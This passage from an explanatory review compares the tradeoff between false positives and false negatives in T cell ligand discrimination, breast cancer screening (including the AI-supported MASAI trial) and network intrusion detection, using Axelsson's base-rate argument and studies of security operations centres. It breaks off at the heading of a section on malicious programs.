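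Accuracy also depends on how the T cell uses the receptor's output. Li and Chou compared two rules, again for ligands whose binding times differ twofold. When the T cell responded the first time any receptor completed all its steps, a longer delay greatly improved accuracy, as long as the contact lasted long enough. When it counted signalling molecules over the whole contact, as Kirby and Zilman assumed, the best delay was about 0.6 times the long-lived ligand's average binding time, and no delay was almost as good.

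Counting was also more accurate than responding to the first activation, provided the receptor produced molecules quickly enough. Li and Chou explain that counting is a second layer of proofreading. Molecules build up while the cells are in contact, the T cell responds if they pass a threshold, and the count resets when the cells separate. Kirby and Zilman's result therefore shows only that a T cell which already counts molecules gains little from more proofreading steps inside the receptor.

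Counting works well only if the threshold suits the length of the contact. In a simulation with contacts of random length, a fixed threshold captured about 0.4 bits of information about the ligand, out of a possible 1 bit. A threshold that rose during the contact captured nearly the full bit. To use a rising threshold, the T cell would need a way to measure how long the contact had lasted, and Li and Chou propose an experiment to look for one.

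### Speed, rare ligands and energy

T cells also have to find a few foreign ligands among thousands of self ligands, and comparing one ligand with another doesn't account for this. Suppose 10,000 self ligands with a 1-second binding time each bind once. With 2.67 steps, they would produce about 1,500 signals, while a single foreign ligand with a 10-second binding time would produce 0.77. Even if the self ligands stayed bound for only a tenth of a second, they would produce about 15. Most self ligands probably bind a given receptor more weakly than this or not at all, but the calculation shows that false signals can outnumber true ones when foreign ligands are rare.

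*Modulation of antigen discrimination by duration of immune contacts* (Morgan and Lindsay, 2023) simulates this situation with one foreign ligand among 10,000 self ligands. The simulated T cell responds as soon as any receptor completes its steps. It discriminates best at an intermediate contact length, because the foreign ligand has too little time to trigger a receptor if the contact is too short, and a self ligand eventually triggers one if it is too long.

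With three steps, no length of contact gave accurate results, even when self ligands fell off 100 times faster than the foreign one. With ten steps, a 15-fold difference was enough for near-perfect accuracy, but the contact had to last between about 3 and 28 hours. The foreign ligand in this model stayed bound for only a second on average, and one that stayed longer could be detected sooner. Faster steps would also shorten the contact needed, but the receptor would waste more energy on steps that don't lead to a signal. Morgan and Lindsay cite estimates that a dendritic cell, which displays peptides for T cells to inspect, meets 500 to 5,000 T cells an hour, so many contacts must be brief. When infected cells are rare, shorter contacts also make it less likely that a response is a false alarm.

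A living T cell may ease this problem by spreading proofreading over several stages. Britain and colleagues built an artificial receptor whose ligand falls off under blue light, so they could change how long ligands stayed bound without changing how many were bound. They measured three successive signals inside the cell and found that the dependence on binding time grew stronger at each stage, so proofreading must continue after the receptor first becomes active. The later of the stages they compared also reset more slowly after the ligand left. They suggest that this lets a T cell respond to a few ligands that bind for a long time, or to many that bind for a moderate time, while still filtering out those that bind most briefly. Natural receptors may spread proofreading across the stages differently, since this receptor was artificial.

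*Balancing specificity, sensitivity and speed of ligand discrimination by zero-order ultraspecificity* (2016) is a theoretical study of one variant of proofreading. It reports that each additional step increased the amount of ligand needed for a response and slowed the response, while specificity stopped improving beyond a certain number of steps.

Franco and Velázquez identified conditions in which a receptor can be both specific and sensitive. With many steps, the probability of a response jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around a critical binding time, which hardly depends on the number of ligands. This requires each ligand to bind a number of times that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so whether a receptor can be both depends on time, as in the exchange between Kirby and his critics. Franco and Velázquez know of no measurement of how often a ligand binds during a real contact,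 so whether T cells meet this condition is unknown.

A receptor also needs energy to discriminate sharply. Without it, every step would run backwards at the rate set by detailed balance, and the receptor could reach its final state without passing through the delay. Franco and Velázquez (2025), in *Critical lack of equilibrium in stochastic kinetic proofreading*, proved for a family of models that sharp discrimination needs more than a minimum departure from chemical equilibrium. Cells stay out of equilibrium by using fuel molecules such as ATP. Even above that minimum, whether a receptor discriminates sharply depends on which reactions the energy drives. The energy requirement is separate from Hasegawa's bound, which limits accuracy by the number of jumps a device makes. The proof also assumes that a ligand survives for a time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With less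 time, the receptor still favours long-lived ligands, but the sharp jump disappears.

Liang and Bao (2026), in *A Universal Control Budget for First-Passage Kinetics*, found a limit on discrimination that more time can't remove. With m checkpoints, a 1% increase in the rate at which ligands fall off can lengthen the average time to a signal by at most about m%. A receptor with two or three checkpoints therefore can't have a discrimination power much above 2 or 3, which is consistent with the measured value of about 2. Adding checkpoints raises the limit, but the closer a receptor gets to it, the more its response time depends on ligand concentration.

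## Breast cancer screening

Most of what researchers know about a T cell's accuracy comes from laboratory experiments and models, because nobody can check the decisions T cells make in a living person. Breast cancer screening decisions are much easier to check. Programmes have followed millions of women for years after their screens, and researchers have run randomised trials, so both false positives and false negatives can be counted.

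Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), usually every one to three years. One or two radiologists read it and recall the woman for more tests if something looks suspicious. A recall that ends without a cancer diagnosis is a false positive.

False negatives take longer to appear than false positives. Screening programmes count them through interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) reports that screening centres in Britain find these cancers by regularly exchanging data with cancer registries. Sensitivity is then the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers.

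This measure counts some cancers as missed that were not visible at screening. In *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, Spanish radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 1,012 women with interval cancers. They judged that 235 of the cancers had been missed and that 174 had shown only minimal signs. The other 603, about 60%, were not visible on the screening mammogram. The measure also leaves out slow-growing tumours that a reader misses and the next screening round finds, because these count as detections.

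Measured sensitivity is also higher in a study that counts interval cancers for one year after a clear screen than in one that counts them for two or three. Bennett and colleagues found 0.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third.

### What a lower threshold buys

The best evidence on moving the threshold comes from a Dutch study, *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026). In it, 21 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked, from −100 to 100, during their normal work, producing 40,829 ratings. Five years later the researchers learned which women had been diagnosed with cancer within two years of the screen, and could work out what each radiologist would have caught at any other threshold.

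At the threshold they actually used, the radiologists flagged 75% of the cancers and 1.7% of the healthy women. They flagged about four women for each cancer they found. Moving the threshold changes this exchange rate a great deal:

| Change in women flagged, per 1,000 screens | Change in cancers found, per 1,000 screens | Women flagged per cancer gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fewer | 0.65 fewer | 15 |
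| 5 fewer | 0.27 fewer | 19 |
| 5 more | 0.14 more | 36 |
| 10 more | 0.29 more | 34 |

Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that Dutch radiologists work at about the best point, because the curve bends there. The bend shows where extra recalls start to find fewer additional cancers, but not whether 34 recalls are too many to find one more cancer, and programmes disagree about that. Recall rates at repeat screens in Europe ranged from 1.4% to 9.6% in 2013–2017, and one American study recommended 12% to 14%.

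English data show the same diminishing returns on a larger scale. Blanks, Given-Wilson and colleagues, in *An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests* (2019), compared 80 screening units with different recall rates. They fitted a curve to the detection of the more serious cancers, meaning invasive ones and high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. At repeat screens, a unit that recalled 4% of women would find 99% of the serious cancers that could be found at any recall rate. Raising that share from 95% to 99% meant 45 more false positives for each extra cancer found, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% meant 317.

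Burnside, Vulkan and colleagues (2018) measured this tradeoff more directly in *Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers*. Across 5.1 million British screens, units that recalled more women had fewer interval cancers, with about one fewer for every 80 to 84 extra recalls.

### When readers differ in skill

Comparisons between units trace out a single curve only if all the units lie on it. Blanks and colleagues make the large assumption that they do, treating differences in recall as differences in how people weigh false positives against false negatives, with skill playing little part.

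*Comparing sensitivity and specificity of screening mammography* (Kemp Jacobsen, O'Meara and colleagues, 2015) compared the United States with two Danish programmes. At a woman's first screen, the recall rate was 17.6% in the United States, 4.3% in Copenhagen and 3.1% on the island of Funen. Sensitivity over one year was 91.8%, 90.5% and 92.5% respectively. American screening therefore recalled at least four times as large a share of women but detected about the same share of cancers. Both countries may be on the same curve of sensitivity against false positives, which is nearly flat at these recall rates. Or American screening may have been on a lower curve, perhaps because most American mammograms had one reader, who had to read only 960 in two years, while every Danish mammogram had two readers, at least one of whom read 5,000 a year. The data can't settle which is right, and the populations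 also differed, for instance in their use of hormone treatment.

The difference accumulates with repeated screening. About half of American women screened every year have had at least one false positive after ten screens, according to *Comparison of cumulative false-positive risk of screening mammography* by Jacobsen, Abraham and colleagues. At Copenhagen's error rates, the figure would be about 13% if errors at successive screens were independent.

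Individual readers also vary. Salim, Dembrower and colleagues (2020) studied 110 Stockholm radiologists in *Range of Radiologist Performance in a Population-based Screening Cohort*. They divided the busiest readers into quarters, whose average sensitivity ranged from 63% to 84%. In *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023) sorted readers in Sweden, England and Norway by whether they found many or few cancers and flagged many or few women. All four combinations occurred, including readers who flagged more women than average and found fewer cancers. Different thresholds on a shared curve can't produce that last combination, but chance can, because the study admitted readers with as few as 500 mammograms. At the Swedish detection rate, such a reader would expect to find one or two cancers.

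Chest X-rays provide a cleaner test, because the hospitals studied assigned them to radiologists more or less at random. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied pneumonia diagnoses in American veterans' hospitals. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, whereas they would have missed less if radiologists differed only in their thresholds. Chan and colleagues explain that radiologists regard a miss as worse than a false alarm, so those who are less able to tell which patients have pneumonia sensibly choose a lower threshold. Skill accounted for 78% of the variation in missed cases, according to SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses*.

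If mammography is similar, high-recall units tend to be on lower curves, so comparing units understates how much any one of them would gain by recalling more women, and therefore how steep the tradeoff is. The Dutch study avoids most of this problem because it varies each reader's threshold, although it predicts the extra recalls from the ratings rather than observing them.

### More evidence from the same woman

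Radiologists do much better when they have an earlier mammogram for comparison. Outcomes for 401,682 English women in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) give a sensitivity of 81% at both first and later screens, but a false-positive rate of 6.8% at first screens and 2.1% at later ones. Age must explain part of the gap, since women at later screens are older and their breasts are easier to read. Still, this looks like what we would expect from the evidence claim, with a second image raising the curve and cutting false positives to about a third without increasing false negatives.

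Adding a different kind of image may also help. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, a 2025 overview of systematic reviews, lists a sensitivity of 60% for digital mammography alone and 91% when tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture, is added. Specificity was about 96% in both cases. The size of the gain is doubtful because another review in the overview reported a sensitivity of 76% for digital mammography alone.

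### The MASAI trial

Artificial intelligence is a different sort of change because the software analyses the same mammogram as the radiologist. The largest randomised test is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

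Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms, and later excluded 19. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who made the decision.

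| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

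The interval cancer counts are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The number of recalls without cancer is the total number of recalls minus the number of cancers found.

Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points and specificity did not fall. The specificity result is much more certain, because each group had over 50,000 healthy women, enough to detect a change of about 0.15 points. The sensitivity estimate is based on 775 cancers, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

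The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading isn't much worse on this measure, but not whether it is better. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues also counted fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but they did not test these differences statistically.

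The AI group had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women than the control group and found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. This gain almost certainly came from a move to a higher curve rather than just a lower threshold, because on the Dutch radiologists' curve, 1.5 more recalls would find about 0.1 more cancers at most. Since both groups had the same kind of mammograms, the two radiologists in the control group must have been leaving some of the evidence in them unused.

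### Studies that found less

Other trials have found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, compares MASAI with two of them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists and AI read the same mammograms, replacing one of two radiologists with AI found 4% more cancers, with an interval from no change to 9% more. AI alone found 2% fewer, which was within the margin the researchers had set. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, and recalls did not change significantly. The review reports a pooled gain of 13%, with an interval from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions. That seems right, because using AI to support a lone radiologist, to replace one of a pair, and to decide whether one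 or two radiologists read each mammogram are different interventions, with no reason to expect the same effect.

Results from routine use are closer to MASAI's. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. In the first, false positives also fell by about a third.

AI software may be nearing the limit of what a mammogram can show. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) tested two versions of a program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the upgrade did not help with the cancers that radiologists had missed. The paper also reports that several different AI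 systems had almost the same overall accuracy on Norwegian data, and suggests that this may be a plateau. This fits the Spanish finding that about 60% of interval cancers left no trace on the earlier mammogram. The evidence isn't conclusive, since systems trained in similar ways could miss the same cancers.

### Cancers that would never have done harm

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. The biopsy correctly identifies cancer, but the woman gains nothing from the diagnosis and may have surgery because of it. These detections have so far been counted as successes.

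Classifying errors as false positives or false negatives does not account for overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed tumour is a true positive, and raises sensitivity, if the threat is cancer as a pathologist defines it, but it is a false positive if the threat is cancer that would cause harm. In that case it is worse than an ordinary false alarm, which ends when further tests find nothing. The division into self and nonself raised a similar difficulty for T cells.

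In the English data, the benefit of extra recalls depends heavily on which cancers count as threats. Detection of serious cancers levels off as recall rises, but Blanks and colleagues found no such plateau for low-grade and intermediate-grade DCIS, much of which may never become dangerous. By their formulas, raising the recall rate at repeat screens from 4% to 5% would mean 1,000 more recalls per 100,000 women screened, which would find about 5 more serious cancers and 18 more cases of this milder DCIS. The extra recalls would therefore find about 23 threats if both kinds count, but only about 5 if the milder DCIS is excluded, and the other 18 cases would then count as harms.

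The same question applies to MASAI. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly equal numbers of women with cancer, yet at screening and in the two years after, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would have been only about 32. So most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Each was either a dangerous tumour caught early, which is the purpose of screening, or a tumour that didn't need to be found.

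The types of cancer give some evidence about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. About half of the in situ cancers were high-grade and none were of the lowest grade, which counts against the most worrying kind of overdiagnosis. The invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European position paper describes as a sign of real benefit. But screening would find small tumours that have not spread whether it was helping patients or overdiagnosing them, and only 21 of the 53 invasive cancers were of the more aggressive subtypes.

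Nobody can tell whether an individual woman's cancer was overdiagnosed, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour there is no way to see what it would have done. Researchers can instead compare groups over time. If the 65 additional cancers were simply found earlier, later screening rounds should find about as many extra cancers in the control group, whereas a gap that never closed would point to overdiagnosis. This test may fail in Sweden, where many regions have already begun to use AI in screening. Women from the control group who now have AI-supported screens would have their harmless tumours found too, so the gap would close whether or not the additional cancers were overdiagnosed.

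## Detecting intrusions in computer networks

In the MASAI trial, doctors diagnosed cancer in 7 or 8 of every 1,000 women. Attacks usually make up a much smaller share of the events on a computer network, so false alarms have been the main practical problem in detecting them.

Intrusion detection systems work in two ways. Signature matching compares activity, such as network connections or system calls, with a list of known attack patterns, while anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it.

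### The error each design tends to make

*Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Aickelin, Greensmith and Twycross, 2004), a review of work up to 2003, reports that signature systems raise few false alarms but miss new attacks and disguised versions of old ones. It also reports that anomaly detectors can catch new attacks but raise many false alarms, because people's legitimate use of computers keeps changing.

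An engineer who makes a signature more general, so that it catches variations of an attack, tends to make it match more harmless activity too. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined the signature rules at a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alarms. Rules that matched some general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increased the analysts' workload, as did rules that raised the same alert repeatedly or didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. When a centre applied better design principles, its workload fell without any loss of coverage, so the old rules must have fallen short of the best available tradeoff between false positives and false negatives.

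An anomaly detector can't calculate likelihood ratios, because it knows how probable an observation is in harmless use but not in an attack. It therefore can't distinguish an attack from an unusual but innocent event, such as an administrator copying a whole database for the first time. *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System* (Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest, 2003) calls learning from harmless use alone one-class learning. Training on known attacks would supply some of the missing information, but it could also bias the detector against detecting new kinds of attack. An attacker may also be able to train the detector to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary, as Beznosov (2012) notes in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*.

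### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked out how few false alarms an intrusion detector can afford. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. His argument runs as follows:

1. Such a site might log 1,000,000 audit records a day, each noting something that a user or program did.
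2. It might suffer two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.
3. By Bayes' rule, if S is the sensitivity and F is the false-positive rate, precision = 0.00002 × S / (0.00002 × S + 0.99998 × F).
4. With perfect sensitivity (S = 1) and F = 1 in 100,000, precision is about two thirds.

Counting records gives the same answer. The 20 intrusive records set off 20 alarms, and the 999,980 harmless ones set off about 10, so 20 of the about 30 alarms are real.

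The table applies his formula to other rates. Its false alarm counts are based on 100,000 events a day because, like Axelsson, it counts ten records as one event.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% | Precision if it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 2% |
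| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 67% |

In the third row, raising sensitivity from 70% to 100% increases precision from 58% to 67%, while cutting false alarms by a factor of ten instead increases it to 93%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions.

This requirement is hard for simple detectors to meet. One common rule flags any measurement more than three standard deviations from its average. If the measurement follows a normal distribution, the rule flags about 0.3% of harmless events, which at Axelsson's site would produce 300 false alarms a day, compared with at most two real ones.

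Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms. In the 2000 journal version of his paper (reproduced in part by Beznosov), he drew on studies of people operating other equipment, such as large ships, to judge that most operators would lose all faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

The rarity of intrusions lowers precision and determines which part of the ROC curve is useful, but it doesn't change the curve itself. At Axelsson's site, the useful part is the far left, where the false positive rate is nearly zero.

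How much a detector catches at a given false-positive rate depends on its evidence. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 puts the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the harmless average. At that threshold, a detector with one reading catches about 1% of threats, but one with six independent readings catches 74%. Axelsson doubted that even signature matching could reach 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of intrusions, but he did not prove it couldn't. He noted that proving intrusion detection impossible in some situation would require well-founded probabilities for both normal activity and attacks.

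The figure of 1 in 100,000 also depends on what the detector judges. If the same site had 1,000 login sessions a day, two of them intrusive, a detector that judged whole sessions would reach the same two-thirds precision with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Glickman and colleagues warn that a system that records anomalies for each packet will probably have different error rates from one that records them for each session, so published rates are hard to compare.

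### Learning a program's normal behaviour

In 1996, Stephanie Forrest's group built an anomaly detector that monitors what a program does. It doesn't have to determine from the program's code what the program might do, which is undecidable in general.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues studied mainly sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 artificial messages chosen to exercise as many of its normal functions as possible, and built a database of about 1,500 permitted pairs by recording which system calls followed which within a short window. They then ran the program under other conditions and calculated the number of pairs missing from the database as a percentage of the maximum possible.

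The table gives their results for sendmail with a window of 11 calls.

| What happened to sendmail | Mismatches with the database |
|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0% |
| An attack that appends text to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Four runs of an attack that overflows its memory through the system log | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| An attack through an old mail alias called "decode" | 0.3% |
| Two attempted intrusions that failed | 0.6% and 2.7% |
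| Two mail accounts forwarding to each other in a loop | 2.3% |

Every attack produced some mismatches, but the forwarding loop, a fault rather than an attack, produced more than either the decode attack or one run of the log attack. No threshold on the percentage of mismatches could flag all the attacks and ignore the loop. Ordinary messages produced no mismatches because the researchers had added every mismatch from normal messages to the database until none remained, so the zero isn't a measured false-positive rate. According to Aickelin and colleagues, the group later reported about four false alarms a day.

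Forrest and colleagues also named attacks they expected their detector to miss. In one kind, the attacker steals a file just before a program restricts access to it, and in another, the attacker uses someone else's account. The program makes its normal calls in both cases, so a detector that monitors only those calls has no evidence of the attack.

### Copying T cells on a network

Hofmeyr and Forrest then built a network detector called LISYS, which borrowed more from T cells:

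1. It describes each connection by the two computers involved and the type of service, and compresses this into a string of 49 bits.
2. It generates random 49-bit strings as detectors. A detector matches a connection if the two strings agree in enough consecutive positions, usually 10 or 12.
3. For the first few days of a detector's life, the system deletes it if it matches any connection. This is negative selection, and the survivors match only things that didn't occur during training.
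4. A surviving detector raises an alarm only after several matches in a short time. The number required is its activation threshold, and its count of matches gradually falls back to zero.
5. A human operator supplies the second signal by saying whether the alarm was genuine. If it was, the detector may become a long-lived "memory" detector with a lower activation threshold, and if not, the system discards it.

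In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simplified version of LISYS, without the second signal or memory, on a network of six computers. They collected 22,329 connection requests over two weeks in November 2001 and trained the detectors on the first 15,000. False alarms fell roughly in proportion to the length of training. Raising the activation threshold also reduced them, and a threshold of about 10 matches gave the fewest.

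Longer training and the activation threshold both do more than trade one kind of error for the other. Longer training gives the system a fuller picture of normal traffic. The activation threshold uses the timing of matches as extra evidence, because attacks tend to cause bursts of matches while harmless anomalies arrive at a fairly steady rate. But an attacker who works slowly enough can stay below the threshold.

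To see whether detection had suffered, Balthrop and colleagues attacked the network with a security scanner, using the settings that had worked well on normal traffic. In the first group of five attacks, they identified two that LISYS detected, a denial-of-service attack and an attack on a file server. The second group was a stealthy scan for open ports followed by a noisy one. LISYS detected nothing wrong in the first half of that traffic, and some new detectors learned to accept it as normal. In the second half, it raised no more alarms than on normal traffic, though the alarms clustered in time. It clearly detected a third attack, a full port scan. Aickelin and colleagues describe the tests as successful in all but one instance, which is more favourable than the original results. Because Balthrop and colleagues ran the attacks at only one combination of settings, we can't tell from their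 tests how many detections were lost by reducing false alarms.

LISYS was also limited because it read only the first packet of each connection. Balthrop and colleagues cite an informal survey suggesting that a perfect detector restricted to those packets would catch at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack. Reading more of the traffic could raise this limit, but better training can't.

Negative selection also had a problem of scale. Aickelin and colleagues report that Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley tried it on other network data and detected less than 16% of the attack traffic. Kim and Bentley estimated that reaching 80% would take 600 million detectors and 1,429 years of computing. Balthrop and colleagues replied that the problem was how Kim and Bentley had represented the traffic. With an alphabet of ten symbols instead of two, each extra position required for a match cuts what a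 detector matches by a factor of about ten, and Kim and Bentley had tried only two match lengths, 4 and 9. At 4, detectors matched so much that none survived training, and at 9 they matched so little that Kim and Bentley couldn't produce enough of them. Intermediate lengths might have worked better, though Balthrop and colleagues didn't test this on the same data.

In a network with many independent detectors, false alarms matter more than misses. Glickman and colleagues point out that each detector's false alarms add to the total, but when one detector misses an intrusion, another may catch it. They think the same is true of the body, where autoimmunity is harmful and defences overlap.

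### Danger signals for computers

In *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*, Aickelin and Cayzer (2002) propose copying Polly Matzinger's danger theory, in which the body responds to signs of damage and not to foreignness alone. They argue that mapping all normal or all abnormal traffic is impractical because both are huge and keep changing. They suggest that a security system react instead to signals such as unusually high or low memory use, inappropriate disk activity, files that change unexpectedly often, and programs that end abnormally. An unfamiliar connection would count as evidence but wouldn't be enough on its own to cause an alarm.

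Such signals would add a second measurement and could raise the curve. They would do little to detect attacks that cause no visible strain, such as copying a few files through a stolen account. Damage signals also arrive late, so Aickelin and Cayzer want them to appear after only limited infection. Harmless faults can produce them too. The forwarding loop that confused Forrest's system would probably do so, since it can bounce hundreds of messages between machines. Aickelin and Cayzer's paper was conceptual, and Aickelin and colleagues wrote in a later review that nobody had yet specified the algorithm for combining the signals with alerts.

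Forrest's group also changed the response to an alarm. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, by Somayaji and Forrest, describes pH, which delays or aborts a program's system calls when they look abnormal. A false alarm that causes a short delay does less harm than one that shuts the program down.

### What analysts see

Axelsson's figures were assumptions, but researchers have since measured the real thing at one site. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's security team, which has nine members, received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. From December 2020 to July 2022, the researchers could sort them by cause:

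| Cause of the alert | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| An attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| A benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. Outside firms the centre hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million of these, and failures in the logging system caused 2.6 million. Another 1.4 million came from joint projects whose websites had outside names but ran on the centre's own machines.

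The 0.01% figure overstates the system's performance, because only three successful attacks produced the 1,114 alerts, and one of them produced 1,101. In another, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which set off a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts.

Whether the rest were false positives depends on what counts as a threat. At least 27% of the alerts were correct if a threat is any hostile act, including a failed one, but almost none were if it must be a successful break-in. The centre's computers are open to researchers around the world, so its traffic may be noisier than a company's.

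The centre's network alerts also gave no useful sign of four of the 11 successful attacks in the full four years. In seven of the 11, the intruder got in through an existing user's account, one of the cases Forrest and colleagues had expected to miss. The centre's users log in from anywhere, so a login with a stolen password looks much like a legitimate one. A lower threshold would give analysts too many alerts about legitimate researchers. Different evidence, such as a second login step that a thief can't complete, is the more promising remedy. Better rules can also help. After missing one case of cryptocurrency mining, the team wrote a rule for it, and that rule produced the only alert that exposed the later case.

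*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false positives and two disagreed, while five agreed that their tools often miss events and six disagreed. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners and found that most of the "false positives" people complained about were benign triggers, meaning alarms correctly set off by activity that turned out to be legitimate. This may explain why an earlier interview study found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a serious problem.

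Low precision can lead staff to ignore a correct alarm and so miss an attack. In 2013, before attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target, a new detection tool raised an alarm about their malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest it may have met with scepticism. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because security teams fear that a false alarm will disrupt the business.

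People may also become worse at judging alarms when real threats are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an experiment in which participants practised on simulated alarms and then judged a new set, 32% of which were real. Those who had practised with 52% real alarms caught more threats and made fewer false accusations than those who had practised with 12%, so they were on a higher curve. A program's curve doesn't depend on the base rate, but a detection system that includes people may have a lower curve when threats are rare.

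The newest evidence suggests that analysts judge alarms fairly well but can't easily explain their decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the cases correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. A 17% error rate would be high if it held for tens of thousands of alerts a day, though a second stage of software can first reduce the number of alerts. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 attacks with two false positives.

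Writing exceptions into detection rules is a quicker way to reduce alerts, but attacks that match an exception can go undetected. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in rule sets. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still describes the low base rate of attacks as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

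### When attacks become more common

The base rate of attacks can change. If AI tools help people attempt more intrusions, as reports in autumn 2026 suggested, a larger share of alarms will be real.

Under Axelsson's formula, a detector's precision rises substantially as attacks become more common. A detector that catches 70% of intrusions with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 has a precision of 12% at his base rate, 22% if intrusions double, and 58% if they increase tenfold. This assumes that the attacks look the same to the detector as before and that harmless traffic doesn't grow. These results contradict Axelsson's own view, which was that an increase in attacks would hardly affect his calculation unless intrusions reached about 30% of activity.

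If intrusions became ten times as common, higher precision would make each alarm more worth investigating, but the network wouldn't be safer. With sensitivity still at 70%, the detector would miss ten times as many intrusions. Many of the additional attacks would fail, and if only successful ones count as threats, precision may hardly improve.

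## Detecting malicious programs

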